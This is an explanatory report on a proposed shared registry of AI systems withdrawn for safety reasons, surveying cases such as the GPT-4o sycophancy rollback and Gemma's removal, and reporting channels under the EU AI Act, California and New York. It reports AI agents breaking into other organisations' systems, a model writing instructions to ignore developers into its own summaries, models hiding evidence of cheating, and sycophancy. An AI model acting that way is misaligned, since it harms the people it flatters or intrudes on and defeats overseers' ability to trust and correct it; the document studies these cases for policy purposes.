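# Shared registries of AI systems withdrawn for safety reasons

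## What counts as withdrawing an AI system for safety reasons

A shared registry of AI withdrawals is a record in which competing developers would list the systems they removed, suspended, rolled back or decided not to release because of a safety problem. Its purpose would be to spread knowledge of hazards beyond the firm that finds them. A developer that finds a hazard in its own system can withdraw the system within a day or two, and its engineers then know roughly what went wrong. But a rival training a similar model by similar methods may never find out, and the same is true of a bank or hospital about to buy a product with the same flaw.

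*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a fictional case in which Company C sells access to a powerful model behind filters that block dangerous requests. Then another firm's model weights leak (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with a copy run it). People use the leaked model to find inputs that defeat Company C's filters, and Company C's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. Company C cuts off every customer. It also informs government agencies and its industry partners, and emergency meetings follow on whether other models need to be withdrawn too. A registry would make this kind of notification routine.

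As of October 2026, there appears to be no operating registry in which competing AI firms record their withdrawals. Some laws require developers to report the most serious failures to authorities, but competitors do not automatically see those reports. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, had hoped from the start that many companies and governments would collect and share such data. Eight years later, McGregor (2026) wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this ecosystem "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He was writing about incident data in general, so his account is consistent with the absence of a withdrawal registry but does not prove it. A few firms could also have a private arrangement unknown to outsiders.

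A safety withdrawal is a developer's decision to remove, suspend, roll back or not release an AI system because of a safety problem. Each entry in the registry records one safety withdrawal. The reporting firm is the one that withdrew the system and files the entry, and a querying firm is one that requests information from the registry.

Firms would query a registry either to screen a system or to learn from past failures. Screening means checking whether a particular system has a withdrawal on record before using it. A bank choosing a model for its customer service, for example, needs only the records for that exact product and version. Learning means finding out which failures have led to withdrawals, whatever the firm or system. A developer designing its next training run may not care whose model failed as long as it can see why. A record without names could still be used for learning,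 but not for screening.

### How a withdrawal registry differs from its neighbours

Several existing or proposed records sound similar, and each has a different thing as its unit.

An incident database collects harms, many of which don't lead to a withdrawal. Criminals commit deepfake fraud at scale, for example, without any developer necessarily taking a system down. Many systems are also withdrawn before they cause harm, because the developer caught the problem first. This difference may matter to firms' lawyers. McGregor argues that companies avoid cataloguing incidents because plaintiffs need a written record of harm, and that many instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws. A withdrawal is plausibly another such analogue, because a firm can record it as a dated business decision without conceding that anybody got hurt,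 though a court might still find the record relevant.

A model register lists the models that exist. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments require developers of large generative models to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The proposal would set the threshold near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4 and make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. Governments would then know who is building which models. But a developer could comply fully and withdraw its model a week later for a serious fault without its competitors finding out, because governments would have to keep the disclosures confidential.

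O'Brien and colleagues borrow the term "threat intelligence" from cybersecurity, where it means information about what hostile actors are doing. For AI developers, they would extend it to include techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, campaigns of abuse, and signs of dangerous behaviour by AI systems themselves. The last category overlaps with a withdrawal registry, but only partly, because threat sharing focuses on attacks and a model can go wrong without being attacked.

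### What European law means by withdrawal and recall

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page of its online guide to the Act, defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop an AI system "in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". A recall is any measure that aims to have a system already "made available to deployers" returned, taken out of service or disabled. Deployers are people and organisations that use a system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The law's 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

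Withdrawal and recall differ in whether the system has already reached its users. A manufacturer of AI-equipped scanners withdraws them when it stops shipping them to distributors, and recalls them when it has hospitals switch off the ones they own. This distinction works for physical goods but mostly disappears for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, where one action both ends new supply and disables existing use. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can stop offering the file but has hardly any way to recall copies already downloaded.

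For a registry, the European terms are too wide in one way and too narrow in others. They are too wide because neither definition specifies a reason, so both a developer that closes an old service to save money and one that closes a service because it gives lethal medical advice are disabling its use. They are too narrow because both definitions apply to an "AI system", while the neighbouring definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" also cover a "general-purpose AI model". Model weights alone on a download site are arguably a model and not yet a system. A model that never left the developer's premises is also hard to place in any supply chain. A safety withdrawal, as defined above, therefore covers both European terms and decisions not to release, but excludes any removal without a safety reason.

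### Restrictions short of withdrawal

Taking a system away is the bluntest of the tools that a developer has. O'Brien and colleagues call the whole set "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups:

- User-based restrictions. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or does the inverse and keeps access only for those on an approved list.
- Access frequency limits, which are caps on how many prompts users can submit, how many calls a model can make to other software, or how many users or applications the model may have at all.
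- Capability or feature restrictions. These include filtering outputs, shortening the stretch of text that the model can take into account, ending users' ability to fine-tune the model (retrain it for their own purposes), and limiting how far it can act by itself.
- Use case restrictions, such as a ban on high-stakes applications, a narrower version of the model for one task, or limits on the outside tools that it can operate.
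- Shutdown. The authors split this into full market removal, powering off the hardware that hosts the model, decommissioning (which can include destroying the model's data and associated assets) and a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

Developers can combine these and trigger them by hand or automatically. In another of the report's invented scenarios, Company A finds that people have built harmful autonomous agents on its model. While keeping the model on sale, the company brings back an hourly limit on prompts for everyone except safety-critical customers on an approved list, and lifts the limit several months later.

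O'Brien and colleagues want developers to have these intermediate options partly because shutting down a model can break customers' applications and send those customers to a competitor. They point to two early shutdowns that were easy by comparison. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that firms will be slower to act once many other products depend on their models.

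A registry could reasonably require an entry when a group of users lost an identifiable version of a system, or never got it, because of a problem with the system itself. Blocking a fraudster would not count, because the reason is the user's behavior. A cap on prompts would not count either, because it slows people down but leaves them with access to the model. Limiting a model to an approved list of customers can count, if the developer cuts off everyone else because the model is unsafe in general use. This rule leaves out some changes that rival developers would like to know about, such as a firm switching off web browsing in its agent after outsiders hijacked it. But including every such change would probably fill the registry with filter updates, so the narrower rule seems a better starting point.

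The scheme assumes that the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from it because they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" once the weights are public.

### Removals from public use

When OpenAI reversed a ChatGPT update in April 2025, it removed one version completely, but the safety reason still took a few days to emerge. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday 28 April began a full rollback to the previous GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

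OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described an update that was "overly flattering or agreeable". It acknowledged that such conversations could cause distress, but it reads mainly as an apology for a flawed personality. On 2 May OpenAI added that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and named safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Georgetown Law's brief, *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, more bluntly describes a model that endorsed harmful and delusional statements. On the fuller account this was a safety withdrawal, but someone who filled in a registry entry from the first notice alone might well have recorded it as a product quality issue.

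The case is an excellent one for learning, because any firm that trains on user ratings could have the same problem. OpenAI had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes, and believed that together these weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead. For screening, the entry would have had almost no value within a day, because nobody could buy the bad version any more. It might even have misled buyers. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch, all under the same name, so a warning against "GPT-4o" would have applied to the sound versions too.

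On 31 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a letter to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models whose weights Google publishes. Asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, a Gemma model had reportedly invented an affair with a state trooper and non-consensual acts, and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* that developers could still use the model through Google's API and anyone could still download it.

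Google explained the withdrawal more by who was using Gemma than by the model itself. In a post reproduced in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* and dated 1 November, the company cited reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended. It told Fortune (2025) that Gemma was "built specifically for the developer and research community". Whitwam suspected political pressure and saw no reason for Gemma to be worse in this respect than other language models.

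Three weeks later the senator wrote again, objecting that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of downstream applications, which the change to AI Studio did nothing to stop (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She said Google considered that change a sufficient remedy. Her description of the company's motives deserves some caution, because she was the injured party and she also accuses Google in the letter of bias against conservatives. Her point about the weights does not depend on those motives or on the accusation of bias, and it agrees with the press reports.

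Google withdrew access to Gemma through only one channel. In the terms used by O'Brien and colleagues, this looks more like a restriction on who may use the model than a shutdown. Whether safety was the reason is open to dispute. False criminal allegations are a real harm, but Google blamed the setting in which the model was used, not the model. The fairest label is a partial withdrawal for a contested reason. An entry that read only "Gemma, withdrawn" would be wrong on the point that matters to a firm querying the registry, because the model that produced the allegations was still available. Tracing the products that others had built from the weights is a separate and difficult problem.

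Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 far more completely, but the evidence does not support calling this a safety withdrawal. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The directive also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards that was available only to a small group of partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, gives the same cause.

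The order was based on a safety concern of a sort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter cited national security without details, and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and that in one instance it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but how to classify the case depends on who made the decision and why. It is fairly clear that Anthropic obeyed a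 legal order while denying that the finding justified it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a safety fix. The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which according to Anthropic blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Disabling the model for existing customers would count as a recall under the European definition, which ignores motive, and Anthropic itself complained of "recalling a commercial model". A registry would do best to list such cases under a separate heading for ordered suspensions. If it left them out, a firm that had read about Fable 5 in the news and found no entry would not know what to conclude.

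The bypass is the kind of information covered by threat sharing, and the firms have started to cooperate on this. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A registry could borrow from this scale, but the scale rates attack techniques, so it would not have applied to a model that flatters its users.

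### Systems the public never had

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a withdrawal that nobody outside the company could have noticed. It had given some of its staff limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) attributes the added risk to persistence, because a model that keeps going for a long time has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company built new evaluations from the failures, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

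This case counts as a safety withdrawal because the model was suspended over a safety problem, even though it had no customers to protect. Recording it would not help with screening, since no one could buy the model, but other developers could learn a lot from it, because a rival with similar evaluations would probably have missed the same failures. The case also shows that any registry of this kind is weak where it relies on developers to disclose what they withdraw. If OpenAI had chosen not to publish, outsiders would have had no missing product or customer complaints to alert them to a missing entry.

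On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that browses the web and uses applications by itself. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement carried in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in keeping to its scope and authorisation, or in how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between laziness, where a model gives up at the first obstacle, and persistence, which may take it beyond what its user allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

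The decision kept a new model from the public and left its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, as the flagship. Neither CBS News nor KBC, the Kenyan broadcaster, reports whether OpenAI set the new model aside, kept it for internal use or went on training it. This is a serious gap for a registry, because if OpenAI trained the same weights further and released them as a later product, an entry under the name GPT-6.1 Astra would not identify that product.

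KBC called the decision a rare case of a major developer pulling a release over safety. It mentioned two models held back earlier, an OpenAI GPT model in 2019 and Anthropic's Mythos earlier in 2026. Anthropic considered Mythos too good at finding dormant software bugs, and released a version for the public some months later. Mythos did what its makers built it to do, and the danger lay in how others might use it. Such cases meet the definition of a safety withdrawal, but a developer reading the registry for lessons would want them listed separately from models that misbehaved.

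Non-release also needs a minimum threshold, because developers constantly train and discard candidate models, and a duty to record each one would produce thousands of entries of little value. A sensible threshold is that the firm considered a particular model for release, or for use by its staff, and rejected or withdrew it on safety grounds. GPT-6.1 Astra and the long-running model both meet this threshold.

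### Training slowdowns and ordinary retirement

Some safety measures do not withdraw any system. In August 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described more urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Slowing training or guarding it more closely changes how a future model is developed, and belongs in the registry only if the firm also suspends or shelves a particular model.

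Ordinary retirement is harder to distinguish from a safety withdrawal, because the two can look identical from outside. Developers retire models when a successor is better or cheaper to run, or when few people still use the old one. Decommissioning, as O'Brien and colleagues use the term, could be routine or an emergency measure. A firm that knows of a safety flaw in an ageing model also has an incentive to bring its retirement forward and announce only the new date. The most usable test is whether the safety problem changed the timing. If the system would have been withdrawn on the same day anyway, it was a retirement. The GPT-4o update clearly counts as a safety withdrawal, since a developer would not ordinarily retire a model three days after finishing its rollout. A two-year-old model withdrawn a few months early is much harder to classify, and a registry would have to rely on the reporting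 firm's candour or on someone with the power to investigate.

| Case | Release status | Completeness | Reversibility | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | In public use | All of one version; the previous version took over | OpenAI could have restored it, but turned to new fixes | Safety withdrawal (rollback) |
| Gemma, 31 October to 1 November 2025 | In public use, weights open to download | One channel, AI Studio; programming interface and downloads continued | Google can reopen the channel; nobody can call back the downloaded copies | Partial withdrawal, safety reason contested |
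| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | In public use for three days | All customers; Anthropic's older models continued | Reversed after 19 days, with a new classifier | Ordered suspension, not a safety withdrawal |
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Limited internal use | Internal access paused | Partly reversed: limited access came back after new safeguards | Safety withdrawal (suspension) |
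| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Never public | Whole public release; GPT-6 Astra continued | Unknown, as is the fate of the underlying model | Safety withdrawal (non-release) |
| Ordinary retirement | In public use, often for years | Usually a whole version | Possible for as long as the developer keeps the weights | Not a safety withdrawal, unless a safety problem changed the timing |

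## Where AI firms report safety failures today

A developer that withdraws an AI system can report the underlying failure to its rivals, an industry body, the public or a government, but no channel now in force makes the withdrawal itself grounds for a report. The closest equivalent is a duty in the EU AI Act that will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Under the other channels, reporting depends on the type of failure, the harm it caused and, often, the firm's willingness to share.

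### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. This agreement is the closest thing in AI to a confidential exchange among rivals. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

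The agreement covers three categories of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out with examples:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from.
- Threats, which means attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe a group of attackers or the route they took.
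- Capabilities of concern, which could cause harm on a large scale. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

The list does not include withdrawals. Members share what they know about a hazard, so a firm could describe a jailbreak in detail without mentioning that it had withdrawn a model because of it. Some withdrawals would also fit the categories badly. The sycophantic GPT-4o update arguably had a weakness that compromised its intended functionality, but the examples in that category are all attacks, and no attack was involved. The failures of OpenAI's long-running internal model fit better, under model autonomy.

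The Frontier Model Forum has described only in general terms what its members have exchanged. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose in biology or cybersecurity. By May it was crediting the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member firms. These are the Forum's own assessments, and neither publication says how many reports were shared, names a model or identifies a firm that changed anything. Members may well have told each other about withdrawals, but outsiders have no way to confirm it.

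Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. These include designing evaluations, strengthening safeguards, planning for incidents and looking for the same flaw in the member's own systems. Choosing a supplier is not on the list, so a member that heard about a dangerous fault in a rival's model could improve its own tests but probably could not use the information to decide whether to buy that model. A bank or hospital cannot consult the exchange. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

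In its May paper, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing of safety information from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and needs no triggering event, while incident reporting starts when an event meets a legal definition and normally runs from a company to an authority. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It also warns that firms will hold back information if taking part in an exchange can oblige them to report to a regulator.

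A withdrawal registry would straddle this division, because a defined event would trigger each entry but the entry would go to competitors. The Forum's warning is reasonable, although its members have an interest in narrow reporting mandates because any broad one would bind them. The Forum also complains that vague definitions lead firms to report inconsistently. This would be less of a problem for withdrawals, because a firm always knows whether it pulled a model and on what day, even if the reason is sometimes open to argument.

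### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, is a proposed body that would collect confidential reports of security incidents involving AI. The proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on 4 August. The drafters modelled SAFE on aviation's confidential reporting system.

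Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of event that members would have to report under the draft: an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses. The intent of the AI system or its operator would make no difference, nor would a belief that the target was a simulation. This matters because in several of the 2026 break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, the agents had been taking part in security tests.

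Members would also have to keep the evidence. The list in Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* includes prompts, traces of the agent's steps, tool calls, logs, credentials, approvals, a complete timeline of the incident, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. A version record of this kind would have let an investigator identify the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

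The draft has several deadlines:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. For customers, Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours once there is a credible exposure of data.
- Within four business days they file a confidential first report with SAFE.
- Within 30 days they publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate and subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
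- Within 90 days they provide an update on what they have fixed.

Splitting the report this way partly answers another of the Forum's objections, that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when firms are expected to know the root cause already. On day four a firm would mostly need to report what happened. But the 30-day step has so many exceptions that a reluctant member could probably keep the public waiting much longer.

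SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and turn them into shared guidance, such as reusable tests and detection rules. This suggests that rivals would usually see lessons drawn from several incidents, plus anything the reporting firm had published, but not the confidential report. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers", able to attend but not direct the work. The draft contains no safe harbour, a legal rule protecting firms from specified consequences of reporting. Axios reports that the alliance is relying instead on the existing habit of sharing threat intelligence in cybersecurity.

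SAFE covers security incidents, so withdrawing a model would not in itself be reportable. If a developer suspended a model for breaking into another company, the suspension would presumably appear in the 90-day update as part of the fix. A suspension for giving lethal medical advice would not be reported under SAFE.

Membership is a bigger problem. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the alliance when it published the draft in August. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found over 100 companies on the alliance's website on 9 October, including Microsoft and Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Four of the Forum's six members were therefore missing. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but did not say whether OpenAI was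 one of them.

The draft does not seem to have become a working system. The alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September, and around that time the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance remained active. Its partners helped Nvidia and Microsoft build a set of tools for testing models, released on 1 December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). But by early December there appears to have been no public announcement that members had adopted SAFE or begun to file reports.

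### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would publish cases of misbehaviour by its own models on a timetable. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the process in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks. If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is 12 business days. Larger investigations, which will generally be complex cases involving third parties, have no fixed limit. If the reviewers overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, the employee can take it to senior leadership.

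This has a clear advantage for rivals over the Forum and SAFE because everybody can read the result. It also covers systems that were never released to the public. One of the first six cases concerned an unreleased model in the Astra family that had inserted instructions into its own work summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A competitor whose agents write summaries for themselves could check them for similar instructions the day after publication. In another case, models in training used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers.

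OpenAI's disclosure procedure applies when a model misbehaves, whatever the company then does about it. OpenAI could disclose that a model hid its mistakes without saying whether it then shelved the model. The procedure also would not clearly apply if OpenAI withdrew a model over a hazard that involved no misbehaviour, such as skill at designing pathogens. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI can therefore change the procedure whenever it likes.

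The most serious cases will often go through the track that has no deadline. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Even if OpenAI found the breach on 31 August, it took longer than the four business days that SAFE would allow for a first report. This happened before the new procedure, but in October Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, still would not commit to a number of days. He promised that the company would contact affected bodies as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, and conceded that it should have been much faster in the Australian case.

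In its continuing review of past incidents, OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if it declines. A registry could do the same without losing much useful information, since a developer trying to avoid a similar failure needs to know how the agent got into a portal, but rarely whose portal it was.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* points out that outside researchers who find a flaw have to contact each developer separately, because reporting it to one does nothing to speed up a report to another.

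### European duties

The duty in Article 20 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these that mentions withdrawal. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers and importers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate and tell the national market surveillance authority what is wrong and what it has done about it.

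Article 20 of the EU AI Act covers most of what a safety withdrawal from the market would involve, and its notice to deployers gives existing customers the information they need. Competitors and prospective buyers get no notice unless they are already customers. The Act's public database is a separate tool that lists high-risk systems. A breach or a risk triggers Article 20, and withdrawal is only one of several possible responses. The article would arguably not apply if a provider withdrew a fully compliant system out of caution.

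Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents are those in which the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. They can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Article 73 does not require a report if a provider withdraws a system before any of these harms occurs.

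Neither article has much effect yet. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 20, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start on the same later dates. Providers therefore probably have little to report under it before then.

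A separate rule has applied to large general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. They must also report to national authorities where appropriate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets specific deadlines. Its signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final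 one within 60 days of resolving it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. Meta declined, but Article 55 still applies to it. The Code covers incidents over the whole life of a model, so in principle it includes failures during development. But it requires a report only after a serious incident, and near misses count only as supporting evidence when the developer sees a pattern connected to such an incident. A developer reporting an incident would list the model's withdrawal as a corrective measure, but a developer that withdraws a model before a serious incident occurs has no incident to report. Rivals have no right to read the reports because the Act binds the authorities to confidentiality.

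### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
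- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk here is, in short, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

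The rule on deception is the most relevant to withdrawals because it can apply even if nobody was hurt and the model was not on sale. Some of the conduct that OpenAI disclosed in September comes close to meeting it, such as models leaving themselves instructions for hiding evidence that they had cheated. But the developer is the first to judge whether such conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it could honestly conclude that a model that hides its mistakes in a spreadsheet is far from causing one.

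Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state could therefore learn of a suspended internal model without an incident, but only if the firm had assessed it for catastrophic risk. The reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office can pass incident reports to other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. Rivals may learn from the annual report that a certain type of failure occurred, possibly more than a year later.

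New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's definitions but shortens the general reporting deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Developers report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, a developer that withdrew a model would have to report only if the underlying failure met the definition of an incident.

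California may soon become the faster of the two. On 18 November 2026, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and requiring firms to report more kinds of incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. This would lead to more ordered suspensions like Claude Fable 5's, and the state would at least know about them. The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

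### Proposals for new channels

Several other plans would require AI firms to report more, mostly to governments. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the US Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that competes with others in Congress. The bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, so it could replace the California and New York duties instead of adding to them.

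In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, joined six governments in a declaration known as the Paris call. The companies promised to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. A warning tied to a shutdown would be much like a registry entry. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed, and that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the commitments.

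The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic looks like the most useful plan for a registry, but it is also the least certain. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). A Chinese summary of that reporting, by 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the body's working name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and includes rules for reporting safety and security incidents among its planned tasks. If those rules covered withdrawals, three of the leading developers would record them in the same form. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, and the founders have not decided who can join.

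### A model shelved before release

The table sets the existing and pending channels side by side.

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What rivals can read | Does a withdrawal alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (voluntary) | None; members share flaws, threats and capabilities of concern | None published | Member firms | Members see what others share | No |
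| SAFE (draft) | Unauthorised access, breach of confidential data, continued probing, certain near misses | 72 hours to customers; 4 business days to SAFE; 30 days for a public report; 90 days for an update | SAFE, affected organisations | Public reports and shared guidance | No |
| OpenAI's procedure (voluntary) | Misbehaviour by a model that staff flag | 6 or 12 business days; none for larger investigations | The public | Everything that OpenAI publishes | No |
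| EU AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | High-risk system breaks the rules or presents a risk | Immediately | Distributors, deployers, importers; the authority if there is a risk | Nothing, unless they are customers | Nearly, for high-risk systems already supplied |
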